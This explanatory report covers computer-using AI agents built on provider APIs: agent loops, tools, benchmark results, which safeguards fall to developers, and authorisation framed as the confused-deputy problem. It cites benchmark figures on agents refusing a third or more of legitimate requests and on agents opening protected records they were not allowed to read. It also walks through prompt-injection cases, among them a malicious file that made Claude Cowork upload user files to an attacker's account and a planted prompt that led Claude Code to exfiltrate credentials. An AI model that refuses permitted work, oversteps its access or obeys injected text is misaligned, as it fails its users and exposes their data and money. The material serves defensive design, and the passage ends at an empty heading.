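# Computer-using AI agents built on developer APIs: permissions, reliability, misuse and oversight

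## How a developer builds an agent that uses a computer

A computer-using AI agent is an AI model that carries out a multi-step task by operating software through the ordinary screen, mouse and keyboard, so the software needs no special preparation. The agent receives a screenshot, specifies clicks or keystrokes, and then receives a new screenshot. Since October 2024, the companies that train large AI models have offered this ability as a component that other firms build into finished agents.

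An agent therefore involves several parties. The *provider* is the company that runs the model and sells access to it, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The *developer* is the person or firm that uses the model to build and run an agent. The *user* is whoever gives the agent a task. For example, Navan, one of the early customers in OpenAI's *New tools for building agents* (2025), is a developer. It built a travel assistant on OpenAI's models, and its users ask the assistant what their employer's travel policy allows. The developer's program sends requests to the provider's model and gets replies through an *API* (application programming interface).

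A model on its own only produces output, mostly text. To act, it needs tools and a program to operate them. A *built-in tool*, such as web search, is one that the provider offers ready-made with the model. The *harness* is the developer's program that carries out the actions the model requests and sends back the results. In computer use, the provider supplies the model, and the developer supplies the harness and the machine. Willison (2024) sums up this arrangement in *Initial explorations of Anthropic's new Computer Use capability* as "You provide the computer".

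### The agent loop

OpenAI teaches developers the exchange with a toy task. A web page has a "Show filters" button and a search field. The agent must open the filter panel if it is closed, then type "penguin" in the search field.

1. The developer's program sends the task to the model, together with a list of the tools the model may use.
2. The model often asks first for a screenshot and nothing else. The harness captures the screen and returns the image.
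3. The model replies with one or more actions, each placed by its coordinates on the screenshot.
4. The harness turns those actions into real mouse and keyboard input on the developer's computer, in the order given.
5. The harness takes a new screenshot and sends it back, labelled with the number of the request it answers. The model then asks for further actions, or it replies in ordinary text and the loop ends.

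Without its brackets and labels, the request in the third step looks like this:

```
click   left button   x = 405   y = 157
type    "penguin"
```

The request identifies the search field only by a point on a screenshot. If the page has shifted since the harness took the screenshot, the click lands on something else. OpenAI also warns developers that a request arrives with the status "completed" before the click has happened, because the status means only that the model has finished writing the request.

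*Computer use tool*, Anthropic's guide to its equivalent product, uses "agent loop" to mean the cycle of request and result that repeats without user input. A long task can take hundreds of turns, so the developer has to set a limit. Anthropic's sample program stops after 10 rounds and OpenAI's after 20, partly to prevent an endless loop from running up a bill.

Anthropic's tool has 17 actions. Most are basic, such as clicking, dragging, scrolling, typing, pressing a key and waiting. Another, zoom, returns part of the screen at full resolution so that the model can read small print. The harness around them is simple in outline, but a developer can easily get parts of it wrong. If it shrinks screenshots before sending them, it must scale the model's coordinates back up, or the clicks will miss. It must also keep the browser or desktop open between rounds. The provider can resume the conversation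 where it stopped, but this does not restore a closed browser session or a lost login.

Google's version works similarly. According to Google DeepMind's *Introducing the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model* (2025), the harness sends the model the user's request, a screenshot and a history of recent actions. After each action, it sends a new screenshot and the current page's URL. The model's reply may also include a request for the user's confirmation, which Google requires for certain actions, such as purchases.

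One click per round is slow, and providers have moved towards handling several actions per round. Anthropic's model can return a batch, such as a click, some typing and a screenshot. The harness runs the batch in order and stops at the first failure, because a later action usually depends on an earlier one. If the click misses the search field, for example, the typed text goes into whichever field is active. After a failure, the harness reports which action failed and which ones it skipped, and the model plans again.

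For its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI recommends that the model write a script to operate the browser or desktop, and that the harness run the script in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach or damage. One script can hold many actions, with loops and conditions, so the model needs fewer rounds with the harness. However, a twenty-line script is harder for a person to review and approve than a click on a "Pay" button, because the reviewer has to understand code.

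### The other tools, and whose machines run them

Computer use is the most general of the built-in tools, but a narrower one is enough for many jobs. Web search lets the model find current pages and answer with links to them. File search finds passages relevant to a question in documents the developer has uploaded to the provider, then adds them to the model's input.

The model's code can run in two places. OpenAI's Code Interpreter, which suits calculation and data analysis, runs it in a container, a sealed-off workspace hosted by OpenAI. Scripts that operate a browser or desktop run in the developer's own environment.

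Agents mostly connect to outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking models to tools and data that others host. OpenAI's *New tools and features in the Responses API* (2025) gives the example of a cosmetics shop. The developer enters the address of the shop's MCP server, the user asks for a pack of toner pads, and the agent adds the pads to a shopping cart without clicking anything on the shop's pages.

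| Tool | What it does | Whose machines run it |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | Finds current web pages for the model to draw on | The provider's |
| File search | Finds relevant passages in uploaded documents | The provider's |
| Code execution (hosted) | Runs the model's code for calculation and analysis | The provider's |
| Code execution (in the developer's sandbox) | Runs scripts that operate a browser or desktop | The developer's |
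| Computer use | Carries out clicks and keystrokes and returns screenshots | The developer's |
| Connections through MCP | Call functions that another service offers | Those of whoever hosts the MCP server |

The table describes OpenAI's arrangements. Anthropic also has the developer's environment carry out every computer-use action. Its reference version runs a small Linux desktop inside a container, with the Firefox browser and the LibreOffice suite. The right-hand column matters for safety because whoever runs a tool is best placed to stop it, so with computer use many safeguards fall to the developer.

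### An invoice agent

Suppose a company wants to spend less clerical time paying its suppliers. A developer, perhaps the company's own software team, builds an invoice agent on a provider's API. The user is a bookkeeper who starts the agent each morning and tells it to process the new invoices.

An email comes in from a furniture supplier with a bill for 4,200 euros. The agent reads it through a connection to the company's mail service. It uses file search to find the purchase order, in which the company ordered the chairs and agreed the price. It then runs a web search to check that the supplier exists and trades from the address on the bill. The old accounting software has no API, so the agent relies on computer use for the last step. It opens the payment form on a virtual machine that the developer runs, types the supplier's name, the account number and the amount, and clicks the button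 that enters the payment.

Firms were already buying agents of this kind in early 2025. Luminai, another of the customers OpenAI named that March, used the computer tool in a pilot at a large community service organisation. Luminai automated application and enrolment processing within days, after conventional automation had struggled for months. The invoice agent is a harder case because it reads text written by strangers, has access to private company documents, and can start a payment.

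### From the 2024 beta to the tools of late 2026

Anthropic was the first to open computer use to developers, releasing it as a public beta on 22 October 2024 with an upgraded version of its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) described the feature as "at times cumbersome and error-prone" and advised developers to begin with low-risk tasks. The model still had trouble with scrolling and dragging.

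OpenAI followed on 11 March 2025 with the Responses API, a set of built-in tools and the Agents SDK, in response to customers' complaints that turning a capable model into a working agent took a lot of trial and error and custom code. The Responses API lets a single request set off several uses of tools and several turns of the model. The built-in tools were web search, file search and computer use. The Agents SDK is an open-source library for agents that hand work to one another, with configurable checks on inputs and outputs and a *trace*, or stored record, of each run. Web search and file search were open to all developers from the start, but OpenAI gave computer use only to selected developers, as a research preview. In May it added Code Interpreter and the MCP connections. By then, OpenAI reported, hundreds of thousands of developers had used the Responses API.

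Google released its equivalent, the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model, to developers as a public preview on 7 October 2025. Google DeepMind had tuned it mainly for web browsers. It showed promise on phones, but Google had not yet optimised it for controlling a whole desktop.

All three companies have since moved on to newer models. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, with computer use as a headline feature. Google opened its latest frontier model to developers on 13 October, as Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Argon*. In November, Anthropic published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and OpenAI published *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, which promises better computer use at lower cost. The tools have changed too. Anthropic's current set of desktop actions dates from August 2026, and the company also offers a separate browser tool that reads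 and acts on the web page itself and doesn't need a full desktop. Everyday adoption is slower. When GPT-6 Astra launched, Forlini (2026) observed in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* that agents of this kind were still not a mainstream part of how most people work on a computer.

### How well the agents perform

The usual benchmark for these agents is *OSWorld*, from the University of Hong Kong and three partner institutions, which tests whether an agent can complete tasks on a real operating system. Anthropic's 2024 beta scored 14.9% from screenshots alone, and 22.0% when allowed more steps. The model behind OpenAI's tool of March 2025 scored 38.1%, compared with 72.4% for people. OpenAI called the model "not yet highly reliable" for work on operating systems and recommended human oversight.

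Agents have since passed the human score. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) presented a revised version of the benchmark that corrected faulty tasks reported by users. DevStyler reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 47.3% on this version and its GPT-5.4 scored 75.0%. By August 2026, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and the leading system, Intelligence-Indeed Agent, at 90.2%. The 38.1% score and the human score come from the original version, so they are not quite comparable with these later results. But the rise from 47.3% to 86.0% took place entirely on the revised version, so easier or cleaner tasks cannot explain it.

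Those tasks take under 30 steps on average. OSWorld 2.0, released in June 2026, has 108 much longer ones, including submitting a reimbursement claim in an expense system and filling out a US student visa application. A skilled person needs a median of about 1.6 hours per task, and Steel.dev, which collects the published scores, gives an average of roughly 318 tool calls per task.

The benchmark has two measures. According to Epoch AI, each task has about 27 checkpoints. The partial score is the average share of checkpoints an agent passes, while full completion counts only the tasks in which it passes every one. An invoice agent that found the right order, checked the supplier and then typed the wrong account number would get a high partial score but no credit for full completion. For a payment, full completion is closer to what the company cares about.

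The best results come from *OSWorld 2.0*, a leaderboard run by Snorkel AI, which helped build the benchmark, and from the providers' own launch announcements, such as OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

| Model | Tasks completed in full | Partial score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 44.3% | 77.7% | Top entry at Snorkel AI |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 41.7% | 77.9% | Modified tasks and grading |
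| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 39.3% | 69.6% | Second-ranked entry at Snorkel AI |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | – | 72.6% | Only tasks that work without internet access |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | – | 69.2% | Same offline tasks; best of three runs |

The test conditions differ too much to rank the agents. Snorkel AI lists Claude Opus 5 twice at its maximum effort setting, once at 44.3% and once at 31.4%. Steel.dev warns that the June and August releases of the benchmark differ in tasks and grading, which may explain the gap. The agents' general level is still fairly clear. In the spring of 2025, the best agent failed most short tasks. In late 2026, the best agents fully complete most short tasks, fewer than half of the long ones, and almost none of the very longest.

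Neither list had an OSWorld 2.0 score for the newest models by early December 2026. Snorkel AI reports their results on Agents' Last Exam, another test of long professional workflows, where the pass rate was 47.5% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 46.9% for Claude Fable 5.2.

Speed and price affect what a developer can use. OpenAI estimated that GPT-6 Astra takes about 40 minutes per OSWorld 2.0 task in a simulation, compared with 75 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Price is harder to determine because recent entries omit it, but the older Claude Opus 4.7 cost an estimated $36 per task and completed 13.9% of tasks.

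### Three ways harm can start

An agent that can enter payments may make mistakes when doing so. Google DeepMind traces the risks of computer-using agents to three sources: users who deliberately misuse the agent, unexpected behaviour by the model, and prompt injections and scams that the agent meets on the web. In March 2025, OpenAI divided the risks into misuse, model errors and "frontier risks", the severe dangers that come with the most capable models. It also had safety checks against prompt injection but did not list it as a separate category. Google DeepMind's categories suit an agent like the one that pays invoices, because much of what it reads comes from outside the company.

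Sometimes the user intends the harm. For example, a bookkeeper might set up a sham supplier and tell the agent to pay its bills. The agent follows its instructions and the software works as the developer intended, but the money is stolen. A developer can also intend harm, by building an agent to commit fraud.

In the second case, everyone means well but the model makes a mistake. For example, it might read 4,200 as 42,000, choose the wrong one of two suppliers with similar names, or click "Save" again because the screen didn't change the first time.

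The third case involves *third-party content*, which is anything the agent reads that neither the user nor the developer wrote as an instruction, such as web pages, emails and files. Someone outside the company hides a sentence in the emailed invoice, telling the agent to send the money to a different account. If the model obeys, the attack is a *prompt injection*. Anthropic warns developers that commands on a web page or inside an image may override their own. Hostile content can also deceive the agent without containing a command. A well-forged invoice for chairs that nobody delivered could fool the agent as it might fool a clerk, which is presumably why Google lists scams alongside injections.

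The three cases can look identical in the accounting software, each showing up as one payment of the wrong sum or to the wrong account, but they need different remedies. If the bookkeeper has to approve each payment, a careful one will catch the misread amount and perhaps the planted account number. This approval step doesn't help when the bookkeeper is the thief.

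## Which safeguards the provider keeps and which pass to the developer

A bookkeeper can approve payments only if someone has built an approval step. Building it is usually the provider's job in a finished product, but it is the developer's job in an agent built on an API. In early 2025 OpenAI released one model in both forms, less than two months apart, and described what changed.

### The same model as a product and on an API

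In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, an agent that could order groceries, make reservations and buy event tickets. OpenAI ran the browser as well as the model, so it could add protections at every point. The *Operator System Card* (2025), the product's safety report, describes them. OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful tasks and to ask the user before actions such as purchases. It also blocked websites that could enable illicit activity. On email and other sensitive sites, a "watch mode" paused the agent when the user became inactive or left the page. A separate monitor paused it when the screen seemed to contain a prompt injection. OpenAI could also improve these protections centrally. After one red-teaming session, in which testers attacked the system to find weaknesses, OpenAI raised the share of test injections the monitor caught from 79% to 99% in a day.

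When OpenAI opened the model to selected API developers that March, it added a section on the API to the system card. The model now worked in the developer's browser or operated a whole desktop, and OpenAI named four added risks.

- The model might make more mistakes outside the browser, the setting it was used to, as its low OSWorld score suggested.
- Developers could edit the system message, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's request. This made a jailbreak more likely, meaning an input that gets the model to do something its provider trained it to refuse.
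- A successful prompt injection could do more damage on a local machine, where the agent may reach files and programs as well as web pages. The agent would also meet hostile text in more places.
- Misuse could grow in scale. A developer's program can send out spam or attempt fraud in far greater volume than a person typing tasks into Operator.

Mistakes and prompt injections would be risks even if every developer meant well, while editable system messages and high volume are mainly a concern when a developer has bad intentions.

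OpenAI's testers then acted as developers. They tried to jailbreak the model into doing tasks it would normally refuse, looked for harmful mistakes outside the browser, and checked whether the model skipped confirmations on sensitive tasks. OpenAI concluded that the existing safeguards helped but that there was "still potential for mistakes or developer misuse". It gave no success rates for these tests, although it had given many for Operator itself, so the tests show that the API version was riskier in some respects but don't measure how much riskier.

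OpenAI carried over Operator's checks for prompt injections and sensitive websites, and supplied a starter kit that runs the agent's computer inside a container. It also expanded its own detection of jailbreaks, large-scale misuse and suspicious patterns of API use.

The first two measures depended on the developer's cooperation. The injection monitor paused the agent in Operator, but on the API it gave the developer "early warning" and the harness had to pause the agent. Developers could also ignore the starter kit and run the agent on an ordinary laptop. OpenAI kept full control only of the monitoring of API use. OpenAI's list of API measures includes neither site blocking nor watch mode, presumably because it no longer controlled the browser and couldn't tell whether anyone was watching it.

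Some finished products fall between these two arrangements. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can operate the user's own desktop instead of a machine run by Anthropic. Anthropic still wrote the harness, so it could build in an approval step for each app and a warning about apps that give access to files or system settings. Anthropic's browser extension, Claude in Chrome, lets the user choose among three permission modes, and in one of them the agent pauses before every action. The user can therefore relax a safeguard that Anthropic designed. But Anthropic keeps control of the detectors that, according to its *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, scan web content for injections before the model acts on it.

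### Who controls each safeguard

The table compares a product like Operator with the API arrangements of OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026. A *classifier* is a separate model that labels content, for example as a suspected prompt injection.

| Safeguard | Who enforces it in a provider-run product | Who enforces it on the API | Who can weaken or remove it on the API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model training | Provider | Provider | Developers and users can weaken it with instructions or jailbreaks, but cannot remove it |
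| Injection classifiers | Provider | Provider, for the tools it covers; developers can add their own | With Anthropic, the developer can opt out or use a custom tool |
| Site blocking | Provider | Developer, in the harness or the network | Developer |
| Confirmation | Provider | Developer's harness; the model may also ask | Developer |
| Sandbox | Provider | Developer | Developer |
| Logs | Provider | Developer records the actions; provider may keep the API requests | Developer controls its own records; the provider's copy depends on its retention terms |

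The developer appears often in the last column because the agent uses the developer's computer. OpenAI tells developers to list the sites and actions the agent needs and to block everything else. The harness should enforce these limits. Developers can also write them into the model's instructions, but OpenAI warns that instructions "do not replace" controls in the software.

The developer and the provider each hold part of the logs. With Anthropic's computer use tool, a session's screenshots, clicks, keystrokes and files stay in the developer's environment, while Anthropic processes the images and action requests that pass through its API. How long Anthropic keeps this data depends on the contract and the model. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* state that Claude Fable 5.2 requires 30 days of retention unless Anthropic expressly authorises an exception.

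Even a provider that stores every request sees only part of what happens. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) describes an attack on Claude Cowork, the company's desktop agent, which works inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer within the real one. An outside party showed that a malicious file could carry hidden instructions and the attacker's Anthropic API key. The agent followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The network filter allowed the upload because it went to Anthropic, which the agent had to reach to work.

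Anthropic couldn't fix this on its servers, where a request from Cowork looks the same as one from any other API client. It put the fix inside the virtual machine, where software could check that each request carried that machine's own credentials. In an agent built on the API, the developer controls the environment where such a check would run.

Providers keep control of the developer's account and can restrict or ban a developer who breaks the rules. If that developer serves thousands of customers, this can affect all of them. In October 2026, Anthropic began letting platforms and resellers identify the end customer behind each request, so that it can restrict one customer without cutting off the whole organisation. This depends on the platform supplying that information.

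### Protections that are on by default

Anthropic's injection classifiers are one safeguard that the provider runs but the developer can avoid. If a developer uses the official computer use tool, the classifiers scan what the computer returns, such as screenshots, with no configuration needed. When they flag a possible injection, they steer the model to check whether the instruction came from the user. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) says the classifiers cost nothing and cause almost no delay.

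A developer can have Anthropic's prompt-injection classifiers switched off by contacting support. Anthropic offers this because the classifiers don't suit some agents, such as those that run unattended. If an invoice-processing agent stops at three in the morning to ask whether a payment instruction is genuine, nobody answers and the work stalls. But nobody is there to notice a successful injection either, so a developer who opts out needs another safeguard, such as a rule that the agent sets suspicious invoices aside until morning.

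Developers can also end up without classifiers by defining their own screenshot and click tools, a common choice that seems unrelated to safety. In May 2026 Anthropic told developers who do this that its built-in classifiers did not run on their requests, and invited them to register interest in extending the classifiers to such requests.

Coverage has grown since then, but apparently not for custom tools. Anthropic's browser tool, launched in August 2026, has the same classifiers on by default. Anthropic's release notes from July to 9 November 2026 list no extension to custom tools, and its current guides describe the classifiers only for its official tools. A developer with custom tools should therefore assume that the classifiers are not running. The agent works with or without them, so the developer could easily miss their absence.

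These developers still have the model's trained resistance to injections, and they can add their own screening. Anthropic's *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections* suggests having a small, cheap model check each tool's output for injections and passing the output to the main model only if it finds none. It also advises testing agents with emails and documents that contain planted instructions. The official tool would save these developers some of this work.

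Defaults can also limit an agent's actions. Anthropic's *Browser use tool* describes 31 functions, four of which are off until the developer enables them. Two of these, running JavaScript in a page and uploading files, are off because they widen what a manipulated page could make the model do. The model chooses which file to upload while it is reading untrusted pages, so a malicious page could get it to send any file that the harness can read. The developer can enable uploads with one setting, but has to write the check that accepts only files from a folder set aside for the task.

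The developer also has to enforce limits that look built in. For instance, Anthropic tells the model that a pause may last at most 30 seconds, but the API doesn't reject a longer one. Switching a function off removes it from the list the model receives, but the model may still generate a call to it, which the harness must reject.

In October 2026 Anthropic took over some of this work by adding classes to two of its programming libraries. The classes run the agent loop, apply the developer's rules on web addresses and files, and call the developer's approval function. The developer still decides what the rules are.

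### What a harness can check in a click and in a script

OpenAI's recommendation that GPT-6 Astra write scripts instead of returning single clicks affects what the harness can examine before anything happens.

Clicks and keystrokes are structured actions from a short, fixed list. OpenAI's computer tool has nine, including click, type, scroll and drag. The harness can go through the requested actions one at a time and stop before the first that needs approval. Anthropic similarly advises that, when a person has to confirm important actions in its tool, the harness should check before each one, because a batch can complete a multistep operation in a single turn.

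The harness can easily block a click, but it is hard to tell what the click would do. The request gives coordinates, and the harness has to work out whether the button at that point reads "Search" or "Pay". Anthropic's browser tool makes this easier because the model can refer to an element of the page instead of a point on the screen, and the harness can then look up the element to identify it.

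With a script, the difficulty is different. For the invoice agent, the model might write something like this:

```
for invoice in invoices:
    page.fill("#account", invoice.account)
    page.fill("#amount", invoice.amount)
    page.click("#save-payment")
```

The button now has a readable name, but the script doesn't show how many payments it will make or which account numbers it will enter, because it takes those from the invoices as it runs. If someone has planted a false account number in an invoice, the bookkeeper won't see it when reviewing the script. A single approval of the script also covers every payment it makes.

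OpenAI's sample program prints each script and runs it only if someone types "yes". OpenAI calls this a conservative demonstration and tells developers that a real system must apply its rules to particular actions, which for scripts means applying them in the helpers and the runtime.

A helper is a function that the developer provides for scripts to call. The invoice agent could have one that enters payments. Each time a script calls it, the helper receives the actual supplier, account number and amount, and can hold the payment until the bookkeeper approves it. The bookkeeper then reviews the payment's details rather than the script's code.

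This works only if the script has no other way to make a payment. A script with full control of the page, like the one above, can click the button itself. The runtime, the environment where the script runs, has to prevent that. For example, the developer could block the script from the payment page and let only the helper use it.

OpenAI warns that some apparent barriers, such as restricting which commands are available inside Python, are not secure. It recommends running scripts in a disposable container or virtual machine that has as little access as possible and is separate from the program that holds the API credentials. The sample program stops waiting for an answer after 30 seconds, but the script can keep running unless the runtime has its own time limit.

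Scripts may also fall outside some of the provider's checks. The developer defines the function that runs them, much like the custom tools that Anthropic's classifiers did not cover. OpenAI's instructions mention a stop for a safety check with the computer tool but describe no equivalent for scripts. Developers who follow the recommendation for GPT-6 Astra should find out whether scripts have such a check before relying on it.

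### Does releasing agents through an API lower safety?

If so many safeguards depend on developers, it may seem that providers should sell only finished products. The argument goes like this:

1. Sandboxes, site limits and confirmations work only if whoever runs the harness installs them and leaves them on.
2. In a finished product, one provider does this for every user. On an API, each developer decides.
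3. Developers differ in skill, care and honesty, so some will leave safeguards out.
4. The provider cannot fully make up for the missing safeguards from its side.
5. Some agents on the API will therefore have less protection than the finished product, and API release lowers safety.

There is good evidence that the provider's safeguards cannot fully replace the developer's. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt. Among ordinary setup steps, the prompt told the agent to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic's trained defences and classifiers look for instructions that don't come from the user, but these came from the employee who was using the agent. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's access to files and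 network connections would have prevented this. When an agent is built on an API, the developer sets those limits.

It is less clear how much developers differ in the safeguards they apply. OpenAI's and Anthropic's guides contain recommendations for developers but no figures on how many follow them. Anthropic's experience with its own products provides some indirect evidence. The long-established isolation software in those products was dependable, and the part that failed was a network filter Anthropic had written itself. Every developer who writes a harness is also writing new software of this kind, often with fewer security specialists. The failure also shows that finished products have security holes, so a developer's harness is being compared with an imperfect alternative.

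The argument shows that some API agents will be less protected, but not that API release lowers safety overall, because careful developers may protect their agents better than the provider does.

Developers can limit what an agent does by narrowing its task. Operator was built for any browser task, and OpenAI had it refuse all banking transactions. The developer of an invoice agent knows what the agent is for, so the harness can restrict it to one accounting program and to payments to existing suppliers, up to a maximum amount. In an extreme example among OpenAI's samples, a desktop agent's harness accepts only a fixed note, the "Select All" command and "Save", so a model that goes wrong for any reason can do very little.

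Releasing an agent through an API lets some developers make it safer than the provider's finished product and others make it less safe. The overall effect depends on how many developers are careless and how careless they are. Suppose, hypothetically, that the finished product causes one harmful action per 1,000 tasks, careful API developers cut this to 0.5, careless ones let it rise to 10, and all developers run the same number of tasks. If 5% of developers are careless, the average is 0.975, slightly better than the product. If 10% are careless, it is 1.45, which is clearly worse. We therefore can't tell whether API release makes agents safer overall without knowing the share of careless developers.

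A model used through the API keeps its trained behaviour, so even if a careless developer adds no safeguards, it still refuses many harmful tasks and often asks before risky actions. OpenAI's testers found that this helped, but developers get the same protection as product users only if the API and the product offer the same model. In May 2025, OpenAI moved Operator to a model based on its newer o3, with extra safety training on when to refuse and when to ask for confirmation, but left the API version on the older GPT-4o (OpenAI, 2025). The credentials exercise also shows that trained caution can do little against a harmful instruction that seems to come from the user.

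The remaining argument for API release is that agents already exist that are built on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without a provider. If OpenAI and Anthropic closed their APIs, some developers would switch to open-weight models, and no provider would then scan their screenshots or be able to ban their accounts. For those developers, API release may well be the safer option.

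How much this matters depends on who would switch to an open model. A fraudster has good reason to switch if the open model is good enough for the fraud. If it isn't, the API gives the fraudster a capability they would otherwise lack. A small firm with invoices to process might instead buy a finished product or keep typing them in by hand, so a carelessly built API agent adds risk for that firm. The firm will probably also keep the provider's defaults. If it uses Anthropic's official tool, it gets the classifiers by default. If it copies OpenAI's sample for running scripts, it gets a prompt before every script, which it may soon be tempted to delete.

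## What the agent can reach and what it is allowed to do

The invoice agent needs a login for the accounting software, and the easiest one to give it is the bookkeeper's. The agent then works in the bookkeeper's signed-in session and can do everything there that the bookkeeper can. Telling the model to only enter new invoices doesn't change what the login allows.

### Access, authorisation and instructions

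*Access* is what the agent is technically able to do with the accounts, files and network connections it has. *Authorisation* is what the people responsible have permitted it to do. *Instructions* are the text that tells the model what to do. For an agent with the bookkeeper's login, the three can come apart:

| Action | Access | Authorisation | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the furniture supplier's payment of 4,200 euros | Yes | Yes | Yes |
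| Enter a payment of 60,000 euros | Yes | Only after a manager agrees | Yes, as one of "the new invoices" |
| Change a supplier's account number | Yes | Only after someone phones the supplier | Not mentioned |
| Open the payroll | Yes | No | Not mentioned |

The login allows all four actions because the bookkeeper sometimes needs them, but a correct password doesn't determine what the agent is allowed to do. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes authorisation from authentication, which only establishes who is making a request. The accounting software can authenticate the bookkeeper's account, but it can't verify that the bookkeeper wanted a particular payment.

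*DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tested whether agents can work out for themselves what they are authorised to do. The agents worked in simulated company systems on tasks such as paying invoices and exporting customer data. Each task came in two versions with the same request, which the company's records permitted in one and forbade in the other. To pass, an agent had to complete the permitted request and do no harm when the request was forbidden. The best of 11 model configurations passed 59.8% of the time.

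Reading protected records too early accounted for 78.3% of violations, while wrong decisions made on sufficient evidence accounted for 9.3%. For example, a supplier might ask for payment to a new account when company policy lets staff open the confidential bank record only after someone has verified the change. An agent that fetches the policy and the bank record together might find that verification has failed and correctly refuse to pay, but it would already have read a record it wasn't allowed to read. The two Gemini 4 configurations read protected records too early in about a third of the forbidden cases. The two GPT-6.2 configurations rarely did, but they refused between 31.8% and 45.2% of legitimate requests.

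Zhao and Lin made these tasks harder after trial runs with models, so the 59.8% figure applies to difficult cases rather than ordinary office work. They also ran a separate set of tasks fixed in advance. On the 12 of those that involved protected records, success rates ranged from 30.6% to 86.1% across models, and telling the agent which checks to perform raised them all to at least 97.2%. Spelling out the checks can therefore help a lot, but the tests contained no hostile text, and Zhao and Lin treat the model's judgement as a supplement to technical limits, not a replacement.

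### What each tool can reach

**Web search** lets the agent read web pages, but every query also sends text out of the company. To check the furniture supplier, the agent might search for its name together with the order, the price and the address of an office the company hasn't announced yet. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* warns that a model may share more private data with an outside service than the user intended, even without an attacker. An attacker can also cause this deliberately. In an example from OpenAI's *Deep research*, a guide to agents that carry out long research tasks, a sales agent reads a customer's record and then opens a web page with hidden text telling it to put the record into its next search. That search sends the record out of the company.

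When the provider runs the search, the query doesn't pass through the developer's network, so the developer's firewall can't stop it. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* describes a similar gap in Claude Cowork, whose network limits don't apply to web search. OpenAI suggests splitting such work into separate calls. For the invoice agent, one call could receive only the supplier's name and search the web, and another could compare the invoice with the purchase order without web access.

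**File search** can return passages from any document in the collections the developer connects. If the company keeps purchase orders and employment contracts in one collection, a warehouse worker who asks about delivery dates might get a passage from a colleague's contract. With OpenAI's research models, a file search request specifies only which collections to search, so the results don't depend on who is asking. The developer can keep separate collections for different groups of staff and have the harness choose between them based on who has signed in.

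**Computer use** gives an agent access to everything the signed-in accounts can reach. Anthropic warns that Cowork has no sandbox between Claude and what is on the user's screen. Cowork asks permission for each app, but a link that Claude clicks in a permitted app will open even if it leads to an app the user hasn't permitted. In Claude Code, Anthropic also varies the level of control by app. Claude can only view browsers and trading platforms, and it can click but not type in terminals, presumably because typing there amounts to running code.

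Under the same-origin policy, a browser normally stops one website's code from reading another site's content. An agent that reads several sites on the user's behalf can carry information from one to another. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, from the University of Washington, demonstrates data theft of this kind in OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas browser. It also finds that the conditions for the attack exist in Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet, if a prompt injection succeeds.

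**Code execution** lets an agent reach whatever the machine running the code can reach. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* lists this access as the environment's files, credentials and network. Developers can easily overlook that a browser started by a program can inherit the program's environment variables, which often hold passwords and API keys. OpenAI therefore tells developers to start the browser with an empty set of variables, and to keep personal files and credentials out of the container.

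**MCP connections** can reach whatever the account behind them can reach, so a mail connection intended for invoices may cover the whole mailbox. Data can also pass from one connection to another. Embrace The Red's *How Deep Research Agents Can Leak Your Data* shows a setup in which text from a user's Outlook email can end up in a query to a different service. Deep research agents often run for more than ten minutes with nobody watching.

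### The confused deputy

Programs with more access than their users caused trouble long before AI agents. *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy, recounts an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and choose a file for its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a system directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to files there. The same directory held the company's billing records.

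A customer learned the name of the billing file and told the compiler to write its debugging output there. The compiler had permission to write to that file, so the operating system let it overwrite the file, and Tymshare lost the billing information.

Hardy traces the accident to the compiler having two sources of authority. It was supposed to use the customer's authority for debugging output and its own for statistics, but it had no way to specify which to use for a given file. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and the change didn't cover other kinds of permission.

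Hardy's solution was the *capability*, a token that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. Ordinary access lists keep the file's name and the permission separate. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the customer would have to supply one for the output file. A customer without a capability for the billing records could not direct the compiler to them, even if they knew the file's name. Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that access control systems and capabilities are fundamentally different.

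The invoice agent is also a deputy, acting for the bookkeeper with the company's access. It reads text from suppliers, who have no authority over payments. If a supplier's email gets the agent to replace an account number, the supplier has used the company's authority. For this reason, Surapani and colleagues classify prompt injection as a form of the confused deputy problem. The problem can also arise from an honest request, as it did when the warehouse worker received part of a colleague's contract.

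A developer can apply Hardy's idea to the helper function that enters payments. The function could accept only a reference to an approved supplier record, instead of an account number, and look up the number itself. The model could still choose the wrong supplier, but it couldn't enter a false account number from an invoice or send money to an account the company has never approved.

### Giving the agent less access

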